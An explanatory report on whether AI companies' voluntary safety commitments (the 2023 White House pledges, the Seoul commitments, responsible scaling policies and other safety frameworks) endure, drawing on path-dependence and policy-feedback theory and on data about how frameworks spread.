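# Do early voluntary commitments by AI companies last?

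## What AI companies promised, and what it would mean for a promise to last

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct when no law requires it. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many of these promises. Most concern safety, including how a company will test a model before release, how it will guard the model against theft, and what it will tell the public. A few recent ones concern the welfare of the models themselves. In the United States, such promises still stand in for federal law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) in early December 2026, and Congress had passed none of them.

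The main families of commitments, by date, are these:

- July 2023: the White House commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on eight promises with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Ayyub and Shakil (2024), in *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, reported the sixteenth signature in July 2024.
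- September 2023 onwards: safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards follow. Anthropic (2023) announced the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own.
- May 2024: the Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia promised, at a summit in South Korea, to publish safety frameworks.
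- 2025: the first welfare commitments. A welfare commitment is a company's promise about how it will treat its AI models in case they have interests that matter morally. Anthropic, for instance, undertook to preserve the weights of models it retires (the weights are the learned numbers that make up a model).
- September 2026: the White House accord. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies have since accepted deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 for carrying it out, though the pledges remain voluntary, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor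 model safety’*, reported.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the eight promises, several of which are fairly specific. The companies promised to "red-team" every major new model, which means having people inside and outside the company search for faults by attacking it. They would test in particular whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, assist in hacking, or copy itself. They also promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to staff whose jobs require it, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-made sound and images. They would publish a report on the safety tests and limitations of each significant new model, and share what they learned about risks through a common forum.

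The last two promises are much looser. One is to prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy. The other is to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change, which the companies already had strong commercial reasons to do.

Two further clauses affect how long the promises could be expected to last. Under the first, promises that mention particular models cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the drafters gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. These promises therefore applied to no product on the market when the companies signed. Under the second, the companies intended the commitments to stay in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. White House officials called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris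 Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The commitments had gaps from the start. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, which Ee and O'Brien wrote for the research organisation GovAI in the summer of 2023, noted that the companies had not agreed on how to decide whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The companies also had not said how the results of red-teaming would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious fault, describe it in the public report, release the model anyway and still have kept its word.

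The signatories also agreed on no means of enforcement. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points to an indirect one. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has in the past treated a company's failure to honour a public promise as such a practice. This gives a voluntary commitment some legal weight, but a company can reduce its legal risk by changing the promise to match its conduct.

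### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The UK and South Korean governments announced the second joint text on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined by February 2025, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the wording. The signatories reaffirmed all eight White House promises under the heading of "current best practices". They included Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu of China, none of which had signed the White House promises.

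The larger addition was a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, each company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and check how close its models had come to them. It was also to say which safeguards would keep the risk below the threshold. If no safeguards could do so, the company would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all", which went further than anything in the 2023 text.

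The companies kept much control over what their promises meant in practice. They set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They could withhold information from the public if publishing it would raise risks or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the benefit, but they were still to share more with their governments. They could also let their approach "evolve", as long as they published the change and their reasons. A company that raises a threshold and explains why arguably still complies with the text.

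### If-then commitments, and who can change them

Much of the safety frameworks consists of if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a named safeguard once a model reaches a named level of capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example. Suppose a company fears that a future model could coach a beginner through making a weapon of mass destruction. It promises that if a model gains this ability, the company will release it only in a form that prevents even a determined person from extracting the coaching, and will store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. The company then tests each new model for signs of the ability. Because the tests are usually easier than the real task, the company may act on an early warning without waiting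 for proof. If the safeguards are not ready when the warning comes, the company holds the model back until they are.

That final step is the pause pledge, the part of a safety framework in which a company promises to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. The arrangement is attractive because people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can all accept it. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away expects the arrangement to require little more than some testing.

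The early frameworks differed in how firmly they committed a company to a particular response if its models became dangerous. OpenAI graded each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. Anthropic defined safety levels with increasingly strict precautions, modelled loosely on the US rules for handling dangerous germs. Google DeepMind named the dangerous capabilities but left safeguards to be chosen case by case, and it allowed itself to "implement additional protocols" instead of pausing. Readers could also disagree about what a company had promised. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing under the heading *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, objected that Anthropic had presented its policy misleadingly because the text did not strictly require a pause.

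The company that writes an if-then commitment into its safety framework can also change it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on proposals from the British government, Anthropic described its policy as a set of protocols that it was "unilaterally adopting", which means it can alter them without anyone else's agreement. The opening lines of the first version called the framework a public commitment that "will evolve over time" (Anthropic 2023). A copy of the company's version list on Longterm Wiki shows revised versions taking effect in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, followed on 24 February 2026 by a version 3.0 described as "a comprehensive rewrite". Karnofsky points out that regulators could enforce the same if-then rule. In that case, a company would have to persuade a legislature or an agency before it could relax anything.

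### Four outcomes

A voluntary commitment can turn out in four ways.

- It becomes law. Codification is the writing of a voluntary practice into law, after which a company can no longer withdraw from it at will.
- Companies keep it as ordinary practice. In the strongest case it becomes a norm, a shared expectation about proper conduct that companies follow, and are criticised for breaking, whether or not a law requires it.
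- Companies drop it or hollow it out. Dropping is open withdrawal. Hollowing out is the weakening of a commitment's content while its name and document remain, and outsiders find it harder to notice.
- It backfires. The usual mechanism is forestalling, the use of a modest private measure to reduce the demand for a stricter law.

These can happen together. A promise can backfire even if the company keeps it fully, because a company that has kept a modest promise is in a good position to argue that legislation is unnecessary.

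Different clauses of a single document can also have different outcomes among these, in which case there is no single answer to whether the document lasted. For example, a company might write a safety framework to meet the Seoul commitments, and a legislature might later make publishing such a framework compulsory. The company might keep testing its models for weapons knowledge because its customers and its own engineers expect it to, but delete the sentence about not developing a model whose risks it cannot contain. Its lobbyists might meanwhile cite the framework as a reason to vote down a licensing bill.

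Companies' conduct under the White House commitments has divided in roughly this way. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen signatories on their public record. The companies averaged 52% across all eight promises but only 17% on the security of model weights. The low security score may partly reflect secrecy, since companies have reasons not to describe their defences.

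### Three tests of a durable norm

Three tests of a commitment's durability are stricter than checking whether it is still on a company's website.

The first is whether companies keep the commitment when doing so requires a sacrifice. Basic red-teaming is a weak test, because the White House text describes it as essential to building successful products, and a company would probably do some of it without a promise. Postponing a profitable release while a competitor goes ahead is a much better test. A company that has made an if-then commitment to withhold a dangerous model, but has not yet built one, has kept its promise without sacrificing anything, so its record so far gives little indication of what it will do later.

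The second test is whether the commitment binds companies that did not write it. A signature is some evidence that it does. The White House list appears in the Seoul text, which shows that at least the wording spread. Better evidence would be a company that never signed but behaves as the signatories do, or that loses customers or staff because it does not. The number of signatures can also fall from one text to the next. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first seven companies in 2023, but neither is among the six that signed the 2026 accord.

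The third is whether the commitment survives a change of leaders or government. A chief executive who believes in a safety policy may keep it going for years, and only a successor's conduct will show whether the company itself had adopted it. Commitments brokered by a government face the same test when a new one takes office. The Trump administration's accord of 2026 is a new text built around internal controls, outside auditors and committees of company directors. It is a sign that governments' use of voluntary promises has lasted, but it is little evidence of whether companies still honour the promises of 2023.

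A promise doesn't pass any of these tests merely because the document containing it survives. The White House fact sheet of September 2023 is still online and unaltered, on an archive site that labels it historical material "frozen in time". A company can completely rewrite a safety framework and keep its title. Withdrawing a document doesn't necessarily end the promise either, because the company may continue the testing it described.

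### Three views

Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the White House commitments would prove "a building block for or a blocker to" regulation, and how much force they would have without legislation behind them. Most later arguments take one of three views. The first, which Karnofsky's primer supports, is that early commitments spread from company to company and give legislators a rule that has already been tried. Sceptics reply that companies keep their commitments while doing so is easy, and let them lapse once they cost money or put the company behind its competitors. Others think voluntary measures can do harm even when companies honour them, because they reduce the pressure on governments to pass stricter rules.

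## How an early measure can entrench itself or undo itself

All three views rest on a claim about how an early measure affects later choices. It may make further steps in the same direction easier, provoke a reaction against it, or change very little. Economists and political scientists have studied these possibilities since the 1980s, mostly in the history of technology and of public programmes such as pensions. They call a process path-dependent when early steps make some later outcomes more likely and others harder to reach.

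### Choices that reinforce themselves

The economist Brian Arthur studied increasing returns, in which a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. The drivers have no preference between the sides, but each does better on the one that most others use. At first, some drive on each side. If one side then gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers switch to it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one. A small payment to switch sides would probably not change the outcome, because any driver who accepted it would face oncoming traffic.

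Arthur's formal model has two new technologies, A and B, competing for buyers. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each buys once and keeps the purchase. Suppose the buyers who prefer B initially value it at 10 points more than A, and every sale adds one point to the value of the technology sold. As soon as A leads by more than 10 sales, these buyers choose A as well, and B never sells again. The chance order in which buyers arrive can therefore decide the market permanently. The result is lock-in, where an arrangement persists because leaving it has become too hard, even if a better one exists.

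When each sale makes a technology less attractive, several technologies end up sharing the market. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so later buyers choose alternatives.

### Two urns

A game called a Pólya urn shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. An urn holds three red balls and one blue. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. The chance of drawing red is red's share of the balls, so it starts at 0.75. It rises to 0.80 if the first draw is red and falls to 0.60 if it is blue.

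The share of red changes a lot at first and then settles, because one more ball makes little difference to an urn that already holds thousands. Nobody can say beforehand where it will settle. *History Matters* gives the result that every final proportion is equally likely if the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Starting with three red and one blue favours red, but any final proportion is still possible, and blue ends up with the majority in one run out of eight. Both colours continue to be drawn however long the run lasts.

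Now suppose the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its share. With three red balls and one blue, the chance of red is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. After one red draw it rises to 16/17, or about 0.94. The chance that every draw is red is 9/10 × 16/17 × 25/26 and so on, which approaches about 0.68, so in roughly two runs out of three blue never gains another ball. For the proportional urn, the same calculation is 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 and so on, which shrinks to zero, so blue is certain to be drawn again however far behind it falls.

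The outcome depends on how the chance of drawing a colour compares with its current share. In the proportional urn the two are always equal, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall and can settle anywhere. In the squared urn, a colour with 75% of the balls has a 90% chance of gaining the next one, so its share tends to rise, which raises its chance further. Chance and share are equal in only one mixture, an even split, and any small departure from it tends to grow. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, proved a general version. Such processes converge on the proportions at which chance and share are equal, provided that small departures correct themselves. In the *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* (1994), Arthur recalled learning that the proportional urn was "a very special case". Modelling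 real markets required letting the chance depend on the share in any way.

*The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2005) gives a proof that the squared urn has exactly one winner, and traces the proof to earlier work on random walks. Each colour has its own clock, and a colour with n balls waits an average of 1/n² minutes for its next one. The order in which the balls arrive then follows the same probabilities as draws from the urn. Red starts with three balls, so its average waits are 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 and so on, which add up to 0.39 minutes. Blue starts with one, and its waits add up to 1.64 minutes. Each colour would therefore collect infinitely many balls in a finite time, and once one colour has done so, the other gets no more. From this start, red wins about 98% of the time. In the proportional urn, the average waits are 1/n and their sum grows without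 limit, so neither colour can collect infinitely many balls in a finite time.

Oliveira also found that if a colour holds 52% of a very large number of balls, its share will almost certainly never fall back to 51%, but that a clear lead can take a long time to emerge. Under the squared rule, the chance that the contest is still undecided after n draws falls only about as fast as 1/n.

Suppose that each new AI company copies an existing safety practice with a probability equal to that practice's share of the industry. The industry could then settle into a permanent mixture of strict and lax companies. If new companies instead copy the most common practice with a probability greater than its share, a single practice takes over, and it could be the lax one. Increasing returns therefore favour whichever practice gets ahead early, whether or not it is a good one.

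### Why politics is harder to reverse than business

Arthur traced increasing returns in technology to four sources. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, found the same four in political life:

- Set-up costs. People who have paid to build an organisation have a reason to keep using it, because starting another would mean paying again.
- Learning. They get better at running it, and think of improvements that suit it.
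- Coordination. An arrangement is worth more to each user when others have adopted it too. Railway gauge is a plain example. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, new railways nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favoured a different one.
- Expectations. People back the option that they expect to win, and in doing so help it to win.

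Pierson went further and argued that political arrangements are usually harder to reverse than commercial ones. Citizens must obey a law they dislike, whereas workers with a bad employer can look for another job. Government agencies seldom have rivals to lose customers to when they perform badly, as businesses do. It is also hard to tell whether a policy has worked, so mistakes can last for years. And a reform can hurt the politicians who pass it, while its benefits often arrive under their successors. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, called the long-term finances of Social Security, the US public pension, "some other guy's problem" and refused to spend political capital on them.

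Many political rules are also difficult to change because their designers wanted them to be. A party that expects to lose power one day may write a law that is hard for anyone to amend, including itself, so that its opponents can't easily undo it. Pierson did allow that governments can sometimes move everybody to a new path at once, as Britain did when it adopted metric measures, though this was a fairly easy change.

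The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis had objected that harmful, avoidable lock-in is rare. They argued that if an option is better in the long run, investors will expect to profit from it and fund it through its early losses. Pierson thought the objection had merit for a firm choosing among products. It is much weaker when the benefits go to people outside the firm, because investors can't collect them.

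### How a policy gains defenders

Pierson and other political scientists used the term "policy feedback" to describe how an existing policy affects later politics through the resources, interests and beliefs it creates.

A measure can entrench itself most directly through the resources it provides. Social Security gives older Americans an income and lets them retire, and the money and free time make it easier for them to take part in politics. A programme may also enlarge the agency that runs it. After the American Civil War, pensions for Union veterans turned the Bureau of Pensions into one of the biggest agencies in the federal government, with an interest in seeing the pensions grow.

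The same pensions also helped organize the people who received them. Theda Skocpol, who wrote the standard history of the pensions, found that more generous payments drew veterans into the Grand Army of the Republic, their main association. The association then set up a committee in Washington to lobby for pensions. Organized recipients can make later cuts very difficult.

Beliefs tend to change more slowly. Surveys in France, Germany and the Netherlands found that people became more supportive of smoking bans after the bans took effect. A rule that had looked like an imposition became part of what people expected in a restaurant. This is probably the most encouraging of the three effects for voluntary commitments, because a norm can hold without a law behind it.

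A private arrangement can build support in similar ways. In the United States, employers' health insurance and pensions created expectations and interests that later reformers had to work around. These benefits are a closer precedent for AI companies' pledges than Social Security is, but still not a very close one, because employees could see what they stood to lose and the government regulated the benefits and gave them tax advantages.

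### How a policy undoes itself

Research on policy feedback long focused on policies that grew stronger. In 2015 the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver drew attention to self-undermining feedback, in which a policy's effects weaken support for it over time. They described three ways this can happen in a democracy.

One way an early measure can undo itself is by imposing losses that an organised group did not foresee. The group may have supported or ignored the measure until the losses appeared. Farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups at first backed European support for biofuels. Some of them turned against it as its effects on land use and food prices became clearer, and the European Union reduced the support without abolishing it. In the United States, electricity companies fought state clean-energy laws harder once they realised what the laws could cost them.

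Politicians can also affect whether a policy lasts, because voters mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. Opponents can attack a policy effectively by talking about its drawbacks, even if its benefits are larger. Supporters may try to time the policy so that voters notice the benefits first. The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, introduced popular protections for people with existing illnesses early on and its charge on people without insurance later.

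The remaining mechanism Jacobs and Weaver describe is the growth of alternatives. People tolerate a flawed policy when they see nothing to replace it with. If experts develop a credible substitute, or switching to one becomes easier, the same flaws become a reason to abandon the policy, even if it is performing no worse than before.

An early measure may also produce no important feedback. Galvin and Thurston (2020), in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool*, concluded that policies do not "even very often" generate their own political support. They cited a survey taken a year after the $787 billion US stimulus of 2009, in which almost two-thirds of respondents did not believe the stimulus had created jobs. Much of the money had gone to things voters would not easily notice, such as repairing pipes and sparing states from budget cuts. Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler,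 in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, likewise argued that feedback effects are "not ubiquitous" and that other influences can offset them.

Galvin and Thurston found that a policy can survive without much public enthusiasm if it has organised backers. In their account, hospitals, insurers and other providers did more than voters to keep the Affordable Care Act in place. The tax deduction for charitable gifts has lasted since 1917 with the help of charities, although most people rarely think about it.

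### The same mechanisms in a safety framework

Evaluation teams are the clearest example of set-up costs and learning in AI safety. A company that has promised to test its models for weapons knowledge needs to hire specialists, write test questions, find a secure way to handle the answers and build software to run the tests. After that, testing the next model is much cheaper. The team will also have learned to tell a real warning from a false alarm caused by a badly written test. Its members' careers depend on the work, so they are likely to object if managers try to close the team.

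These investments entrench some parts of a framework much more than others. A pause pledge requires almost no equipment or daily practice until it is used. Testing models doesn't make a company better at pausing, and the company could keep its entire evaluation team while raising the level of danger at which it promises to stop. The learning can also lose its value if new models get nearly every test question right, because the company can no longer use the old questions to tell a worrying model from a harmless one and has to pay for a new set.

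Shared templates could produce the coordination effect, because each company that adopts a template makes it more useful to the others. If companies describe risks, thresholds and safeguards under the same headings, an outside evaluator can reuse its methods, a customer can compare suppliers, and a government can ask every company for the same document. The Seoul commitments provided the start of a template by listing what each signatory's framework should cover.

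But a template can standardise the headings and leave their content open. Two companies may both publish a threshold for biological risk and so fill the same box on an auditor's form, even though one threshold is far higher than the other. Arthur's warning about inferior technologies applies here too. If auditors, customers and officials all build their procedures around thresholds that companies set for themselves, they will find it harder to switch to thresholds set by a regulator, even if most of them come to think a regulator would set better ones.

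Expectations could entrench a practice through customers and investors. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might ask for a safety framework because its own insurer wants to see one. An investor might treat the lack of one as a sign of poor management. Once companies expect these questions, even a sceptical chief executive has a reason to publish something. Expectations can also undo a practice. A company that believes its rivals are about to abandon a costly safeguard won't want to be the last one paying for it, and may drop it first, even if nothing about the safeguard itself has changed.

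The cost of compliance is the most likely source of self-undermining feedback. Once a model reaches the level named in an if-then commitment, the company may have to spend heavily on security or delay a product that its investors are counting on. The company gets public credit as soon as it signs, but bears the cost later. Politicians who put a law's benefits before its costs hope to gain supporters in the meantime, but an if-then commitment may not attract a growing group of supporters who will press the company to keep it when the cost arrives.

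The companies are themselves the organised interest that suffers the loss, and they may not have foreseen its size. Loss aversion would then add to the pressure to relax a safeguard, because executives can point to customers who have already gone to a competitor, while the accident it is meant to prevent has not happened.

Having more alternatives to an early commitment could improve safety or weaken it. Better monitoring of a released model, for instance, might do more for safety than an older rule against releasing it. But a company might also replace a firm limit with a promise to publish a report and call the change an improvement. The 2026 White House accord, with its outside auditors, adds to the alternatives. Whether such an addition strengthens the earlier commitments depends on which old obligations a company drops when it takes on the new ones.

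### Where the theory fits badly

A voluntary pledge is hard to entrench mainly because the company that made it can rewrite it. Pierson contrasted firms with political institutions in this respect, writing that a firm's owners are "in a strong position to remake their organizations as they choose". Repealing an American law usually requires majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, whereas Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times on its own authority. If such a policy lasts, it must be for reasons other than the procedural obstacles that protect a statute.

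Arthur's models have a related limitation, which is that they treat choices as permanent. Buyers in the technology model choose once and keep what they bought, and nobody takes a ball out of the urn. This makes an early lead much more secure than it would be if buyers could change their minds every few months, as AI companies can. There are also few AI companies, whereas the proportions in the urn settle only after a great many draws. If all six signatories of the 2026 accord followed some practice and one of them stopped, the share following it would drop by 17 percentage points.

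A voluntary pledge may also have few defenders. Pensioners receive a payment every month and would notice a cut. A safety framework protects the public at large, including people who have never used the product, but its main benefit is that certain disasters don't happen, and no one can point to an attack it saved them from. Voters could not see the effect of $787 billion in public spending, so they are unlikely to defend a threshold in a technical document.

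Galvin and Thurston's findings suggest that organised backers might make up for this. The obvious candidates are testing firms, auditors, insurers and the companies' own safety staff, who all have some stake in the work continuing. But most of them depend for their income on the companies they would need to oppose. A hospital can lobby for a health insurance law without depending on those who want to repeal it, whereas an evaluator who lobbies against its largest client may lose the contract, and an employee may lose their job. Safety staff can still resign publicly or refuse to do certain work, which gives them some influence, particularly if they are hard to replace.

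AI companies also face a great deal of competition, whereas Pierson thought political arrangements last partly because they face so little. Investors will support a costly safeguard if they expect it to win customers or prevent a ruinous lawsuit. They have less reason to support one that mostly benefits people who will never pay the company anything. Pierson's reply to Liebowitz and Margolis is therefore a problem for anyone who hopes that markets will preserve good commitments. The same market pressure that removes waste can remove a valuable safeguard, because both appear as costs in the company's accounts.

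Private pledges could still produce feedback. A framework might change what engineers regard as competent work, or give legislators a text to copy. It might also have the less welcome effect of reducing demand for a law. But the evidence from pensions and health insurance can't establish whether these effects occur or how strong they are.

### What the theory would need

Path dependence can protect a pledge only if abandoning it would have consequences for the company that the company can't simply waive. Pierson described how rulers have solved a similar problem. If a king promises not to seize his subjects' wealth, they may not believe him and will then invest less. If he gives parliament control over taxation, the promise becomes credible and the economy grows faster, so he can end up better off by giving up that power. An AI company could similarly write a safeguard into its customer contracts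 or give an outside body the right to block any weakening of its framework. A legislature could impose the consequences instead, and Pierson describes most enacted policies as "remarkably durable".

The pledge would also need defenders who can oppose the company without much risk to themselves. An auditor paid from a common fund is better placed to do this than one the company hires and can dismiss. Insurers might defend the pledge if they had to pay for the damage caused by a failed safeguard, since relaxing the safeguard would then cost them money. These defenders must also be able to see what has changed. When a company quietly raises a threshold, nobody suffers a visible loss, so its opponents have nothing to organise around until something goes wrong.

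Each company may be willing to keep a costly safeguard only if its rivals do too. A joint pledge helps only if every company can check on the rest and expects a breach to have consequences. Otherwise, after a single departure, the remaining companies may stop expecting each other to comply, and the arrangement can collapse. Governments have an advantage because they can require everyone to move at the same time, as Britain's change to metric measures illustrates.

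With these additions, the theory makes testable predictions. Companies should become more likely to adopt a safeguard as more of their competitors do. When they revise their frameworks, they should leave the expensive clauses unchanged, at least while rivals keep theirs. A company that weakens one should lose customers, staff or legal protection as a result. If companies instead keep their evaluation teams and the standard headings but loosen the thresholds whenever a model approaches them, only the procedures have become entrenched, not the limits.

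## The view that early commitments spread and prepare the way for law

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR described such policies as a first step that companies worried about safety could take by themselves, and expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". Supporters of this view think early commitments still help because they spread from one company to the next, and because legislators find it easier to pass a law when companies already do much of what it would require.

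### Why supporters expect promises to lead to law

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training AI from human feedback, spent part of 2023 refining responsible scaling policies and urging companies to adopt them. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he argued that the policies would make effective regulation "easier rather than harder". Officials would have a starting point that they could improve in stages, and knowing what companies already did would help them write and defend a rule. Companies would meanwhile build up the procedures and experience that many forms of regulation need, and the idea that AI calls for serious precautions would become more respectable.

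Christiano thought a competent government would regulate at once. If the voluntary policies had seemed likely to get in the way of regulation, Christiano would have had "significant reservations" about them. Christiano had mostly seen people propose such policies where the likely alternative was less action, and the argument would change if a strong bill were close to passing. Christiano disclaimed expertise in politics, and the prediction rests on judgement and conversations with policy specialists rather than a study of past cases.

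Holden Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, published a year later, presents voluntary adoption as a way of "prototyping, battle-testing, and building consensus around a potential framework for regulation". A company that finds one of its tests gives false alarms can replace it within weeks, whereas a legislature that had made the same test law would need to pass an amendment. In Karnofsky's timetable, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish if-then commitments over the next one to two years, while the early adopters learned which procedures were practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. Regulators could then make the proven practices compulsory, perhaps as early as the second half of 2026.

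Karnofsky conceded that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and wanted governments to regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. He also has an interest in the matter, since he now works at Anthropic on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to his Berkman Klein Center profile.

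In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford made the historical comparison that supporters often rely on. He wrote that safety rules commonly develop in stages. Individual companies set their own policies, and then governments and industry agree on broad goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. Practices that work become industry best practice. If too few companies follow them, or they prove too weak, legislators make them compulsory and may add to them. His example is aviation, where airlines adopted, through their trade associations, safety practices and technical standards that later became the foundation of federal rules.

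Wildeford also described how a common practice could, without a new statute, gain some legal force over companies that never promised to follow it. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often considers what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for weapons knowledge, a developer that skipped the test and caused harm would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

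### Anthropic's theory of its own policy

When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it gave a four-part account, written with hindsight, of how it had hoped the 2023 version would work.

Anthropic first meant the policy to put pressure on its own staff. If the company could not launch or train a new model without certain safeguards, its teams would treat those safeguards as urgent. Rivals would then introduce similar policies in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which a company gains something from better safeguards, such as customers or the trust of officials, and its competitors have to match them. Anthropic hoped that the policies would eventually become industry standards or inform legislation.

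Anthropic also expected the thresholds to lead to agreement about risk. When one of its models reached a dangerous level of ability, the company would apply the safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. It knew it probably could not manage some of the later safeguards alone, such as protection against misuse by governments. It hoped that by the time its models needed these safeguards, the danger would be clear enough for governments to help.

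Anthropic judged that the pressure on its own staff had worked. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards, including programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for material about chemical and biological weapons. It also counted it as a success that other companies had followed its example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies built similar screening.

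The hoped-for agreement about risk mostly did not emerge. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The US federal government moved slowly. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 partly for these reasons.

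California, New York and the European Union did begin to require safety frameworks. The theory predicted that legislators would act after a company showed them that its model had crossed a threshold, but they adopted the practice of publishing a framework without waiting for that.

### How far the frameworks spread

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the companies' frameworks that could be found, with dates. After Anthropic's policy of September 2023, OpenAI published its framework on 18 December and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Anthropic wrote that both had acted "within a few months", which is a fair description for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months. The South Korean company Naver and the American start-up Magic published theirs in June and July 2024, soon after the Seoul summit.

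No other company published one for the next seven months. Then Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia all published theirs between 3 and 17 February 2025. The deadline set in Seoul was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February. That brought the total to twelve companies, and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026.

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, including four that joined after the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published no framework by December 2025: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). Two more were partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve, or 60 per cent of the signatories, had delivered what they promised,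 including ten of the original sixteen.

The twelve frameworks have much in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the versions in force in December 2025 and counted how many contained each element.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
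| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds of dangerous capability | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promised to update its policy, which is an easy promise to make. A third of the companies set no conditions for halting development, although the Seoul text had called for them.

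Frameworks with the same headings can also differ in content. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared how three companies defined a dangerous ability to carry out cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depended on how much additional harm a model was likely to cause. OpenAI's depended on what the model could do, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had earlier left the matter undecided, and version 3.0 of its policy had no cyber threshold. The companies also relied heavily on their own private tests, so outsiders could not easily check whether a model had crossed a threshold.

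### Whether it was a race to the top

If companies were competing to have the best safeguards, good clauses should spread from one framework to the others. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, Cohere lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

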